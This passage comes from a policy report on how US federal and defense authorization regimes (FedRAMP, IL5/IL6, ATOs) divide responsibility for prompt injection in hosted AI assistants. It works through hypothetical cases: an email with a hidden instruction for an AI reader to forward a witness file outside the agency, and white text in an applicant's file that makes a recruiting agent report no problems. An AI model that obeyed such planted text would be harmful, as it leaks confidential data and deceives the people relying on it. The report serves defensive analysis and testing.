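The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an ATO, but the model itself does not. The system's authorization package includes the model's security evidence, which covers where the model came from, its training background, and the results of scans and tests. For a commercial model, the vendor holds most of this evidence, so the mission owner depends on what the vendor will share. Adding a model to an approved system usually requires no new authorization, though the authorizing official can demand one and should if the risk has changed.

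The people responsible for a system choose which controls to apply. The system owner records any departures from the baseline in the security plan, and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the result. The team must track any unmitigated risk.

The guide also excuses authorizing officials from responsibility for a model's performance, but advises them to consider performance figures. Prompt injection is hard to classify as a performance or security problem because its effects can look like poor performance. A bad summary, for example, is a security failure if a stranger's hidden instruction caused it. An official who treats resistance to injection as a performance matter may assume someone else is checking it.

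This guidance is not binding by itself. The document describes its contents as tailoring guidance and best practices, and each component may meet the requirements in its own way. However, the policies it cites are binding, including DoD Instruction 8510.01, which requires every system to have a valid authorization before it operates.

In September 2025, two months after this version of the guide, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace a process that relied heavily on checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and emphasizes automation, continuous monitoring, inheritance and reciprocity. The guide already describes a continuous ATO, which depends on constant monitoring and active defense, but acknowledges that the department has yet to define the criteria for AI systems. Continuous monitoring suits a model that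 the vendor replaces every few months, but it will detect a weakness to injection only if someone adds a test for one. Greater reliance on inheritance also makes it more important to know what the first assessor tested.

### The models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's main portal for generative AI, is a large-scale example of this division. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined on August 31, 2026. A contract dispute with Anthropic derailed the department's plan to add Claude. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the portal reached that number in a week in September.

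The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War under a 2025 executive order, said at the launch that every tool on the portal was certified for CUI and IL5. It also said that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. An IL5 service can therefore read text that anyone could have posted on the open web.

Users can add their own material. ChatGPT Mil offers files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant set up for a particular job. In March 2026, Google added a tool for building agents to Gemini, which Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, described as intended for unclassified work. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the tool is open to all 3 million personnel and requires no coding experience. The agents can carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment."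 Personnel had built 100,000 agents by April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

Some agents may have access to more than uploaded files. The Defense Standardization Program's August 2026 slides, *Demystifying GenAI mil for Standards Research*, describe agents that connect directly to a departmental data platform and query live datasets. The slides mix current and planned features, so these agents may not be in general use yet.

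It is hard to say who the mission owner is for one of these agents. In DISA's guides, a program manager selects a service, builds a system and takes it to an authorizing official. With Agent Designer, a supply clerk can combine a model, some documents and a set of instructions into a small application in an afternoon and share it with the whole office. If the portal's own authorization covers that application, an official accepted the risk before knowing what the clerk would build. If it doesn't, the department could have 100,000 systems in need of an ATO. The first reading is much more practical and probably the one in use, but it means no official considers each agent's exposure to hostile text.

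Little has been published about how the department assessed these services. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, Nextgov, 2026) reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for CUI began in February 2026, that in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, and that its release followed months of security testing. It arrived about two months later than the official expected. The Department of War's announcement gives the impact level and the permitted data but doesn't describe the testing. The testers may well have tried prompt injection, and a mission owner with access to the authorization package could find out.

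It is also unclear how ChatGPT Mil reached IL5. DISA bases that level on FedRAMP High, but ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification is a 20x pilot at Class C, the equivalent of Moderate. OpenAI may have used a cloud that already met the higher standard, or a Defense organization may have sponsored a separate assessment.

### Whether isolation stops an injection

Network isolation is the most visible protection that IL5 and IL6 add, but F5's *IL5/6 won’t save you* (2025) argues that it doesn't keep hostile instructions out. F5 reasons that these levels defend networks and data, while an injection works on the model through text the model has permission to read. Limiting the model to read-only access doesn't solve this, because the model can still reveal what it has read. F5 has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a gateway that inspects prompts and answers, and it offers no measurements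 of how many attacks the gateway stops.

F5's central point has support from parties that don't sell its product. The department's AI guide lists injection attacks as a threat to AI systems in use and makes no exception for isolated ones. OpenAI's offline search for FedRAMP customers is also exposed, because a cached page can still carry a planted instruction. Neither example demonstrates an attack inside an IL5 or IL6 network. The stronger reason to believe F5 is that a model processes a sentence the same way whatever network it runs on.

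Still, isolation does a lot to limit what an attacker can gain.

| Route | At IL5 | At IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider types instructions to the assistant | Closed to anyone without a Defense login | Closed to anyone without access to the Secret network |
| The assistant reads a hostile web page | Open if the service searches the web | Closed, unless someone copies the page onto the network |
| The assistant sends data to the attacker's server | Narrower, because the department filters traffic at its boundary | Closed, because the network has no path to the internet |
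| An authorized document contains the instruction | Open | Open |
| The assistant misleads its user or misuses its permissions | Open | Open |

Even classified networks receive documents from outside, because analysts need news reports, manuals and captured files. When files move between networks of different classification, the department can use a cross-domain solution, a device that enforces rules on what may pass. Such a device can reject malicious software or a forbidden file type, but it would most likely let through a sentence asking the assistant to favor one supplier.

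F5 overstates the danger of leaks in one respect. If a read-only assistant on the Secret network runs with its user's permissions, a planted instruction might make it print the contents of another file. But the user could already open that file, and the attacker never sees the text. The danger is greater when an agent can read more than its user can, as might happen if a colleague built it from restricted files and then shared it.

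Isolation does much less against an attacker who only wants to change the agent's answer. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced autonomous agents at IL5 and suggested that recruiters use them to analyze applicants' files, flag problems with security clearances and fast-track strong candidates. Applicants write much of what goes into those files, and one could hide a line of white text telling the agent to report no problems. The recruiter would then see a clean summary. The applicant would not need access to the network or a way to get data out of it, and the attack could work even if the vendor held a valid provisional authorization and every administrator were a U.S. citizen. Whether anyone caught the false summary would depend on how the recruiting office had set up the agent and whether a person still read the file.

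## One agency assistant, control by control

Suppose a federal agency that investigates workplace safety complaints builds an assistant for its case officers, who spend much of the day reading mail from employers, witnesses and lawyers. The assistant can search the agency's case files, read incoming mail and send replies. It calls a language model that a vendor hosts under a Class D certification (formerly FedRAMP High). An agency could build an assistant like this today.

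An employer's representative writes to ask for more time on an open case. Further down the message, the representative has added an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the case's witness file to an outside address. A case officer then asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer the routine requests.

### The path of the message

1. The agency's mail server receives the message. Its spam and malware filters find nothing wrong, because the sender is genuine and the message contains only ordinary prose.
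2. The agency's program asks the mail connector for new messages, and the connector returns the text.
3. The program searches the case files and retrieves material on the same case, including the name of the witness file.
4. The program assembles a prompt from the agency's standing instructions, the officer's request, the message, the case material and a description of each tool the model may ask to use.
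5. The program sends the prompt to the provider's API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The text now enters the certified offering. The provider checks the agency's credentials and the format of the request, runs any filter it has, and passes the prompt to the model.
6. The model writes its response. If the injection works, the response includes a request to use the mail tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the witness file as the attachment. The response then leaves the certified offering.
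7. The agency's program reads the request, fetches the file and hands it to the mail server, which sends it.

The model can't send mail itself. It can only write a request, which the agency's program carries out or refuses. The hostile text is in the certified offering for perhaps a few seconds, during steps 5 and 6, and the agency's systems handle everything before and after.

AWS's *Securing generative AI* advises developers to assume an injection can succeed, and to pass the user's identity to every system the assistant calls. In AWS's example, a shopper tells a chatbot to treat them as another customer and asks for that customer's orders. The request fails because the order system checks who the shopper really is.

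That check is less useful to the safety agency. The shopper was the attacker, but the case officer is honest and is allowed to open the witness file and send mail, so both requests would pass. Checking the officer's identity would still keep the assistant out of files the officer can't open. The agency would lose that protection if it ran the assistant under one account with access to every case.

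A limit on recipients would help more. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which covers the commercial version of ChatGPT Enterprise, describes a setting that restricts the recipient field of a send-mail action to approved domains. The safety agency can't allow only its own domain, because its officers regularly write to outsiders. It could have its program allow only addresses already in the case record, which would block the message in the example. But the employer's representative is also in the record and could have asked for the file to be sent to their own address. To stop that, the program would need a rule about which documents each party may receive, and only the agency knows what that rule should be.

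### The controls on each side

The table divides responsibility for ten controls in this example. The control names come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the SP 800-53 catalog. The division is typical for a hosted model, but a real agency would need to check its provider's matrix. NIST has not yet explained how the controls apply to assistants. By October 2026, it had produced only an outline for predictive models under its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, whose title uses the government's new term for AI.

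| Control | Provider's part | Agency's part | Evidence the agency inherits | What that evidence does not show about injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Check the agency's credentials and keep customers' data apart | Check what each officer may read and send | Tests of login and customer separation | Whether the assistant misuses access that the officer really has |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Control traffic within and out of the service | Decide which files may go to whom, and enforce it in the mail tool | Network rules and data flows for the offering | Whether a case file can leave through the agency's mail |
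| AC-6, least privilege | Limit its own staff and service accounts | Limit the accounts behind search and mail | Reviews of the provider's accounts | How much an injected instruction could reach |
| SI-10, input validation | Reject malformed API requests | Check retrieved text, and the recipient and attachment in each tool request | Tests with malformed requests | Whether a well-formed request contains a hostile instruction |
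| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch the service for intruders and abuse | Watch for odd searches and outgoing mail | Monitoring plans and reports for the offering | Whether anyone would notice an ordinary email that no officer requested |
| AU-2, event logging | Log API calls and administrators' actions | Log retrieved messages, tool requests and approvals | The provider's list of logged events | Which message caused which action |
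| CA-3, information exchange | Document the offering's connections | Approve and document the links among the assistant, mail and case files | Records of the provider's connections | What outsiders can write into the agency's sources |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Attack the offering | Attack the assembled application, including through planted mail | The provider's test report | How the model behaves with the agency's prompts and tools |
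| SA-9, external system services | Oversee its own suppliers | Set security terms for the provider and check that it meets them | The certification package | Whether the provider promised any resistance to injection |
| IR-4, incident handling | Handle incidents in the service | Handle incidents in the application, including shutting off tools | The provider's response plan and exercises | Who investigates if every component worked as designed |

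AC-3 (access enforcement) and AC-4 (information flow enforcement) are easy to confuse. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces NIST's explanation that flow control regulates where information can travel, in contrast to who may access it. In the example, access enforcement works, because the officer may read the witness file and the assistant opens it on the officer's behalf. Flow control fails, because the file then goes to someone who shouldn't have it. The file leaves through the agency's mail server, so even excellent AC-4 evidence from the provider would have no bearing on this failure.

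Logging and monitoring overlap too, but good logs don't guarantee a quick response. In OpenAI's commercial product, the log for a connected app records what ChatGPT sent to the app and what the app returned. OpenAI aims to deliver 99 percent of events within 30 minutes and keeps the log files for 30 days, so a customer that needs them longer has to download them. An investigator could use such a log to trace the witness file back to the employer's message, but only long after the file had been sent. In the safety agency's own application, the provider never sees the mail server, so only the agency can log the sending.

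Responsibility for incident handling is hard to divide. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in its hosted-model service, and the customer responds to incidents on its own side. In the example, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored, but nobody broke into the provider's service, so the provider could reasonably treat the failure as a poor answer rather than an incident. The agency would need its own plan for shutting off the mail tool, finding other messages with similar passages and working out what else had gone out. It should expect to use that plan, since Microsoft (2026) calls prompt abuse one of the most common real-world failures in AI applications.

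### Kinds of inheritance gap

An agency could fill in every row of the table, receive an ATO and still have no working defense against the employer's message. This could happen in at least five ways.

**The agency never builds its part of a control that it marked as inherited.** Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, publishes a condensed responsibility matrix for its FedRAMP Moderate cloud. The matrix lists AC-3, AC-6 and AU-2 as shared with customers. It marks the entire incident response and system and information integrity families, the latter of which includes SI-4 and SI-10, as inherited, with "None" for the customer's responsibility. That may be fine for a customer who uses Atlassian's product unmodified. If the safety agency's provider published the same matrix and the agency copied "None" into its security plan, the agency would have no procedure for the morning the witness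 file went out. The provider never took on that work, because it has no access to the agency's mail tool.

**A control is in place, but only in its older sense.** For SI-10, the provider can show that its API rejects malformed requests, but the employer's message would pass that check because it is valid text in a text field. AC-4 has the same problem. In a guide for federal customers, Microsoft counts policies that restrict which connectors can reach sensitive data as satisfying AC-4 in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. Blocking the mail connector would stop this attack, but the safety agency approved that connector, and a policy that only lists approved connectors would let the witness file through.

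**Neither side tests a shared control.** The provider's penetration testers attack the API but don't have the agency's prompts, case files or mail tool. The agency's testers attack the web page where officers log in but don't test the model, because the responsibility matrix assigns it to the provider. Both reports are accurate, but no one has tested how the assistant handles an email containing malicious instructions.

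GitLab's government service has a version of this problem. GitLab conducts annual penetration tests of its authorization boundary, but the gateway that connects its product to a language model runs outside that boundary, in the agency's environment. GitLab scans and patches the gateway software before agencies download it, but the agency decides whether anyone penetration-tests the gateway as deployed.

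**A feature or connector is outside the certified scope.** Google offers Gemini for Government at FedRAMP High, separately from its 20x pilot certification. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, which Google last reviewed in September 2026, lists the status of each feature. The connectors for Gmail and for third-party services are authorized at High but still under review for the Defense Department's IL4. Some features have neither authorization and stay available unless the customer turns them off. Others can't be turned off, so Google advises agencies to assess the risk and train their staff not to use them. Even with trained staff, an injected instruction might make the model use one of these features.

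Google's guidance also shows how staying within the authorized scope can remove a defense. Google's Model Armor filter screens prompts and responses, and Google Cloud says it can identify injection attacks. The filter is authorized at High but still under review at IL4, so the guidance includes steps for IL4 customers to turn it off. A mission owner that followed those steps would comply more fully but have one less check on incoming text. It would also have fewer approved connectors through which an attack could arrive, because the Gmail connector is under review at IL4 too.

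The status of a feature can also be hard to establish. Google Cloud lists its no-code Agent Designer as under review at IL4, although the department has offered it to its personnel on GenAI.mil since March. The department may have approved the tool separately for its own portal, or Google's page may be out of date.

**Someone changes the application after the assessment.** Providers change models and features, as FedRAMP's notification rules allow, but a setting can also expand an app's permissions. If an administrator of commercial ChatGPT Enterprise turns on both the read and write actions of an app, OpenAI also selects an option that automatically enables any action the app gains later. Unless the administrator chooses to review new actions by hand, an agency could test an app that only drafts mail and find months later that it can also send mail. GitLab commits to completing the applicable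 FedRAMP process before it makes new AI features available to government customers.

The agency can cause this kind of gap by itself. If it gives the assistant access to another office's cases, an injection can reach more files than it could during testing. No provider would send a notice, because the certified offering has not changed.

### Four ways to build the same assistant

The safety agency chose to write its own application, but it could have bought more or less of the assistant from a vendor. Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that builds prompts and calls tools, and people's use of the application. The customer always keeps some responsibility for use, and the more it builds, the more responsibility it takes on for the other two layers.

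The table shows who controls each part of the example under four common arrangements. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights and run the model themselves.

| Part of the example | Bare model API | Platform with filters and an agent builder | Finished assistant with connectors | Open-weight model on certified infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and network | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
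| Choosing and testing the model | Provider tests, agency picks from its list | Provider tests, agency picks from its list | Mostly provider | Agency |
| Injection filter | Agency, apart from any built into the API | Provider builds it, agency turns it on | Mostly provider | Agency |
| Code that puts mail into the prompt | Agency | Provider builds it, agency configures it | Provider | Agency |
| Mail connector and sending tool | Agency | Either | Provider, except for custom ones | Agency |
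| Which files and tools each officer may use | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency |

The worked example uses a bare model API, which may include few features. For its FedRAMP Moderate service, for example, OpenAI lists seven supported methods, mostly for exchanging text and files with a model, and none of them sends mail. An agency that wanted an assistant to send mail would have to build that feature and its tests itself.

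On a platform, the provider supplies more of the controls, but the agency still has to configure them. An agency that builds an agent on Amazon Bedrock can attach a guardrail (a configurable filter) and enable a preliminary step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe to process. AWS's *Prompt injection security* leaves both for the customer to set up. The preliminary step also seems poorly suited to this example, because AWS describes it as checking what the user types. The officer typed a harmless request, and the hostile text arrived later, in mail that a tool fetched. An agency would need to test whether its chosen filter also checks that text.

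If the agency buys a finished assistant, the certified offering covers much more of the message's path. The provider's code fetches the mail, builds the prompt and sends the reply through the mail system. AWS points out that a customer in this position can't directly implement controls inside the application, so it has to study the provider's design documents and independent audit reports. The agency still chooses what to connect to the assistant and what the assistant may do without human approval.

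In one passage of its whitepaper, OpenAI requires a user to confirm any action that changes data in an outside system. In another, it lists options for administrators that include asking only before important or sensitive actions, and allowing broader use subject to OpenAI's own protections. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that an officer would see where the witness file was going before it was sent. It should check the confirmation setting and make sure its FedRAMP workspace has one, since OpenAI cautions that commercial announcements don't necessarily apply there.

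If the safety agency wrote its own connector to the case files, that part of the assistant would fall outside what OpenAI vets or certifies, though OpenAI would still screen some of the traffic. OpenAI tells customers to treat any data sent through a custom connector as shared with an outside party.

An agency that hosts an open-weight model is responsible for nearly everything. Google Cloud maintains the authorizations for its serving infrastructure, but makes customers responsible for deploying, configuring and securing any third-party model they run on it. AWS says the customer must also verify that the model files come from a trusted source and that nobody has altered them. In return, the agency controls when the model changes, so its injection tests stay valid until it decides to replace the model. But no vendor will retrain the model for the agency when someone discovers a new kind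 of attack.

Microsoft recommends that organizations start with finished assistants because these require the least expertise to design and secure. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells a range of them under the Copilot name, but the advice is sensible for an office with no AI security staff. However, a finished assistant gives the agency fewer places to add its own checks. For example, the agency may be unable to add a rule about which documents each party to a case may receive, which would be easy in a program it wrote itself.

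A product's category doesn't determine who is responsible for what either. GitLab sells a finished service, but an agency that wants its AI features has to run the gateway, choose the model provider and set up the network between them. The agency therefore has duties from three of the four arrangements.

### The responsibility matrix and the secure configuration guide

An agency learns its share of this work mainly from two documents the provider writes. One is the customer responsibility matrix. AI service providers usually keep the full matrix in the certification package, which agencies have to request. OpenAI, for example, offers agencies its shared-responsibility expectations, assessment scope and list of supported features through its Trust Portal.

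A matrix based on SP 800-53 has a row for each control, not for each attack. An agency that searched one for "prompt injection" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do, even though prompt injection involves at least the ten controls in the table above. It would do better to work out what the customer's part of each relevant row means for its own mail tool.

The other document is the secure configuration guide, which explains how to set the product up safely. FedRAMP introduced it because the matrix wasn't providing that explanation. In a draft of the rule, *RFC-0015 Recommended Secure Configuration Standard*, FedRAMP acknowledged that the existing workbook containing the matrix met the requirements of an executive order on cybersecurity, but said it did not effectively support the order's intent because customers need simple, easy-to-follow instructions.

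The final version, FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026), applies to both Rev5 and 20x certifications at Classes B, C and D. It took effect on March 1, 2026, with a grace period that ended on July 1. A provider must include:

- instructions for securely accessing, configuring, operating and decommissioning the top-level administrative accounts, which control the customer's access to the whole service
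- explanations of the security settings that only those accounts can change, and what the settings do for security

FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that the guide also explain security settings available to less privileged administrators. It also recommends that providers publish the guide, start administrative accounts on secure defaults, and let customers export their settings and compare them with those defaults. The guide should have a version history, which an agency could use to check whether a recommended default has changed since its last assessment.

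These rules would help the safety agency if it had bought a finished assistant. A setting that lets the assistant send mail without asking clearly affects security, so the provider must explain it if only a top-level administrator can change it, but the explanation is optional if a single office's administrator can. The recommendation on defaults covers accounts when the provider first sets them up and doesn't specifically address a feature added a year later. The guide is less useful to an agency that uses a bare API, because the most important settings are in the agency's own code.

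FedRAMP's rules for the guide don't mention AI, so providers decide how much to write about injection. Google Cloud tells agencies, on its public configuration page for the 20x Class B version of Gemini for Government, to configure access management, network perimeters, encryption keys and audit logging according to their own policies. Those settings could limit what an injection reaches, but Google doesn't mention injection there, so an agency would have to work that out itself.

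OpenAI takes some of these choices away from the agency by requiring a fixed configuration file for the command-line version of Codex. In the commercial product, a file of this type can control when the coding agent must ask for approval, how tightly the software confines it, whether it can search the web and which outside tools it may use. These settings all affect how much damage an injection can do. If the FedRAMP file also sets them, OpenAI is choosing part of the agency's defense, and the agency should find out what OpenAI chose.

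### What providers publish about the customer's share

Because most matrices are available only on request, the providers' public documentation is the easiest place to see whom they hold responsible for prompt injection. This documentation is general product guidance, so an agency's contract and its provider's certification package could assign responsibilities differently.

AWS is the most direct about who is responsible. It secures the Bedrock service and the infrastructure under it, but writes that "preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection lies with the customer." It compares the problem to SQL injection, where a cloud company supplies a secure database and the customer writes the code that queries it. The comparison fits the safety agency's program because that program joined the employer's message to the officer's request.

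AWS's advice on prevention relies heavily on the same comparison. It tells customers to remove or escape special characters, check that input has the expected format and use parameterized queries, the standard defense against SQL injection. These steps would protect the case database from a badly formed search, but they would leave the employer's message intact. AWS also gives more useful advice, which is to limit privileges and test applications regularly for prompt injection.

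Microsoft divides responsibility for prompt injection differently depending on the product. Its *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes Microsoft responsible for the infrastructure, model hosting and "platform-level safeguards", and holds customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks." *AI Security Ideogram* (Ailani and Abdelaal, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, divides the work in more detail, attack by attack. For indirect injection through documents and tools, it makes the customer responsible for configuration, such as a strict list of allowed connectors, and Microsoft responsible for signals from its platform. It lists the protection as built in for the finished Copilot products, and makes other companies responsible for their own finished AI services. Whoever creates a plug-in has to secure it, whether Microsoft, a third party or the customer.

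Under this scheme, if the safety agency wrote its mail tool itself, it would be responsible for the tool in all four arrangements. Responsibility for the model's decision to use the tool would depend on whose product the model was part of.

Microsoft has also published advice for federal security officers. *A CISO's Guide to Securing AI* (bryanlopez, 2025), a post on its public-sector blog, lists prompt injection first among new threats. It advises agencies to restrict AI to the data and functions it needs, treat every prompt and response as potentially compromised, and test repeatedly, including for defense against prompt injection. An agency that followed this advice would probably find the problem with its mail tool before the employer's representative did.

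Google's general statement for its agent platform makes customers responsible for securing their own applications, testing them regularly for vulnerabilities and monitoring them for incidents. It doesn't mention prompt injection. These duties most likely include it, since an application that follows hostile instructions has a vulnerability. But a security team used to scanning for outdated software could do everything on Google's list without considering prompt injection.

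OpenAI writes mainly about its own defenses. It trains its models to resist injection, blocks links to untrusted destinations and monitors app activity. For custom connectors, it says the customer's administrators "should monitor for prompt injection attacks" and enable only integrations they trust. Its checklist for customers enabling apps covers logins, domains, permissions and logs. In it, OpenAI suggests running a standard set of prompts with a pilot group to confirm that each person sees only what they are entitled to see. The case officer in the example would pass that test, because the officer was entitled to see the witness file. The checklist does not include sending the pilot group a message with a hidden instruction.

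## The view that the present division is sound

On one view, the present division rightly makes the agency responsible for prompt injection. FedRAMP certifies a component that many agencies can reuse, and each agency authorizes the system it builds around that component. The harm from an injection occurs in that system, and only the agency knows what data the assistant can reach, what its tools can do and how much harm is tolerable.

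FedRAMP takes this view in general terms. It tells agencies to treat the program as "a reuse system, not a paperwork substitution," meaning they should rely on the provider's assessment and put the effort they save into their own decision. AWS, unlike FedRAMP's guidance, applies the argument to prompt injection when it tells Bedrock customers that prevention is their job.

### One model, two tolerances for harm

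Suppose a press office uses a hosted model to summarize published news, and a workplace safety agency uses the same model to read and send mail. Tests show that a planted instruction works once in 200 attempts. The press office could reasonably accept that rate, because an editor reads each summary and the worst likely result is an embarrassing sentence. The safety agency probably couldn't, because one successful attack might send a witness's name to the employer. A provider therefore couldn't set a single acceptable failure rate that suits both offices.

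OMB divides the decision the same way. Under *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process*, part of the 2024 memorandum governing the program, the FedRAMP Director decides how much risk is acceptable in a FedRAMP authorization, and each agency's authorizing official decides how much is acceptable for the agency.

The agency also controls some of the simplest fixes. The safety agency can remove the mail tool or have an officer approve each message, without waiting for the provider to retrain the model.

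The example shows that the agency has to decide whether one in 200 is tolerable, but the agency doesn't necessarily have to measure that rate itself. How readily a model follows planted text depends partly on the model, which both offices share, so a single test could inform both decisions. Each office would still need to test its own application.

### What reuse saves

OMB set up FedRAMP partly to help agencies avoid duplicating effort (OMB 2024). Without a shared assessment, a vendor with forty agency customers could face forty reviews of the same data center. Agencies would pay for much of that work through staff salaries and the vendor's prices.

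The saving depends on how quickly services get through FedRAMP. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as a program in crisis at the start of fiscal year 2025, when final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes close to two. Only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Computing* (2026) drew on interviews with officials at 24 large agencies, 15 of which reported difficulty obtaining authorized cloud services. Supporters of the present division can fairly argue that every extra demand on providers, including injection tests, risks lengthening the wait again.

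The evidence on reuse is less complete. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported GAO's finding that use of FedRAMP rose 60 percent from 2019 to 2023, although some departments still bought services outside the process. The finding does not measure how much work each agency avoided. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures publicly on its Marketplace, which makes the avoided work harder for outsiders to check.

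### The legal basis

Congress created the presumption of adequacy in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. Under 44 U.S.C. 3613, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate." Agencies must also use existing assessments as far as practicable.

Congress limited the presumption in two ways. The presumption doesn't change an agency's duty to secure its systems under FISMA, and the agency head can still find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's.

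The presumption of adequacy covers only the assessment and materials in the package. If nobody tested the model with planted instructions, the package contains no such test for an agency to presume adequate. An official who treats a certification as proof that the model resists prompt injection has therefore misread the law. Supporters of the present division can accept this, since they already assign that question to the agency.

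OMB limits the presumption to agency systems at or below the impact level of the authorization, and only while the provider meets its continuous monitoring requirements. FedRAMP considers it critical that the provider share its monitoring information with every agency customer.

The agency-use rules, which FedRAMP (2026) released on June 24, set out agencies' duties. The rules took effect on July 4 with no grace period.

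An agency must complete the ATO process for any information system that uses a certified service. It must also "review the Secure Configuration Guides supplied by Providers and configure relevant security settings." If a guide explains how to stop an assistant from sending mail without approval, the safety agency can't ignore it. This duty helps much less when the guide doesn't cover prompt injection.

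FedRAMP also tells agencies that they "MUST NOT require additional information or materials" from a certified service beyond those FedRAMP requires, unless the agency head or an authorized delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need. That official must then notify FedRAMP.

The same exception applies to a preference for Rev5 or 20x, so an agency that prefers Rev5 for its penetration tests can't require it without a finding of demonstrable need.

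The statutory presumption will expire on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk (2026) reports that FedRAMP intends to keep the Consolidated Rules stable through the end of 2028, a year past that date. OMB could probably continue a similar policy, because the Act (reproduced in FedRAMP, 2022) leaves intact its general authority over agency security. But the Act would no longer require agencies to presume the assessment adequate.

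### Asking for a provider's injection test results

The main objection to the present division is that it can discourage an agency from asking how a model performed against planted instructions. FedRAMP doesn't specifically require a provider to run that test, so asking for the results may go beyond its requirements.

The final wording fits this case more closely than the draft did. In FedRAMP's May preview (2026), the rule barred agencies from placing "additional security requirements" on a certified service. The final rule keeps that phrase in its title, but its text covers "additional information or materials," which would include test results. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to December 1, lists no changes to the agency-use rules since their release except corrected links.

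The rules treat requesting and requiring differently. The table applies them to the safety agency.

| What the safety agency does | Finding of demonstrable need | Notice to FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the penetration test in the package included the model | No | No |
| Asks the provider to share injection test results that aren't in the package | No | Yes, after asking |
| Makes those results a condition of using the service | Yes | Yes |
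| Requires the provider to add an injection filter | Yes, under the Act and OMB's memorandum | Probably |
| Sends planted messages to its own assistant | No | No |

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart. A question about the scope of a test in the package is clearly a request for clarification, which FedRAMP allows without notice. A question about how often the model failed may require a number that isn't in the package. The safety agency could ask for that number and then notify FedRAMP.

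FedRAMP's guidance, *Ongoing Agency Authorization*, is more restrictive than its rule. It tells agencies to avoid even requesting additional information unless they have a demonstrable need. It also refers agencies to the rules for their explicit duties, so the rule should prevail, but a cautious security officer who reads only the guidance might never request additional information.

The history of the rules supports the looser reading. The May preview of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also advised agencies not to request extra vulnerability information without a demonstrable need. FedRAMP removed a rule of this kind the day after the June release, saying that the general rules already covered the subject. Those rules let an agency request information and notify FedRAMP afterward.

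### What an agency can test for itself

None of these limits stops an agency from attacking its own application. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* tells agencies to test their implementation before they authorize it. Its examples are checking that logins work, logs arrive, settings stay in place and staff can carry out recovery procedures. None involves hostile text, so the agency would have to add that test itself.

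FedRAMP also suggests that agencies run a short pilot, if their policy allows it, using public information or information whose loss would do negligible harm. Such a pilot suits injection testing because the safety agency can invent the case, the witness and the hostile email. It could write the planted instruction in fifty ways, direct outgoing mail to a test mailbox and count how often the assistant tries to forward the file. It could then repeat the test with a filter turned on or with fewer permissions for the assistant.

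This would be better evidence for the authorizing official than the provider's results, because it would cover the agency's own prompts, tools and permissions. It would also show whether a control outside the model, such as a rule about recipients, stopped the message after the model had followed the instruction.

The provider's results would be more useful earlier, when the agency is choosing a model. Without them, an agency comparing four services would have to build and run four pilots. If thirty agencies each ran similar tests on the same model, they would duplicate effort in the way OMB created FedRAMP to prevent. The case for reuse therefore supports at least some shared injection testing, even if each agency must still test its assembled application.

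### Whether the exception is enough

Supporters can reply that Congress provided the exception for agencies with unusual needs. OMB's example is an agency that needs extra controls to meet specific legal requirements for its use of a system. If a law protected the identities of the safety agency's witnesses, the agency could make a strong case that it needs to know how easily an outsider could make the model disclose them.

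The procedure isn't especially demanding either. The agency head can delegate the decision, and the agency must notify FedRAMP but doesn't need its approval. But the FedRAMP Director decides whether the agency's need justifies more FedRAMP work on a revised package. An agency can therefore make its own finding without obtaining the same evidence for everyone else.

The exception is harder to use for a common risk like injection, which threatens almost any assistant that reads outside text, because an official may struggle to explain why this agency has a special need. But the Act doesn't require the need to be unique, and OMB presents legal requirements only as an example of such a need. The official should therefore be able to defend a finding that cites the assistant's access to witness files and its ability to send mail.

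OMB's second ground for overcoming the presumption is that the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for authorizing the service. This ground fits prompt injection less well, because a package could document hundreds of controls properly but lack one important test, and many officials would hesitate to call that a substantial deficiency. An agency that relied on this ground would have to document its reasons.

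An agency with a valid finding may still not get an answer from the provider. The agency-use rules bind agencies, so a provider that has no other duty to share its results could refuse. A large department could threaten to buy from a competitor. An agency with a few hundred users would have less influence, and might have to choose between testing the service itself and giving it up.

FedRAMP can help without changing the basic division. OMB allows expert-led red team assessments at any point during or after authorization, and a red team could test a model with planted instructions on behalf of every agency. FedRAMP may also require a provider to share more detail about a vulnerability during a review or investigation (FedRAMP, 2026), although this may cover an injection weakness only if it counts as a vulnerability. Because both powers are discretionary, they show that the present system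 could produce shared evidence about injection, but not that it regularly does.

### Whether agencies can do their share

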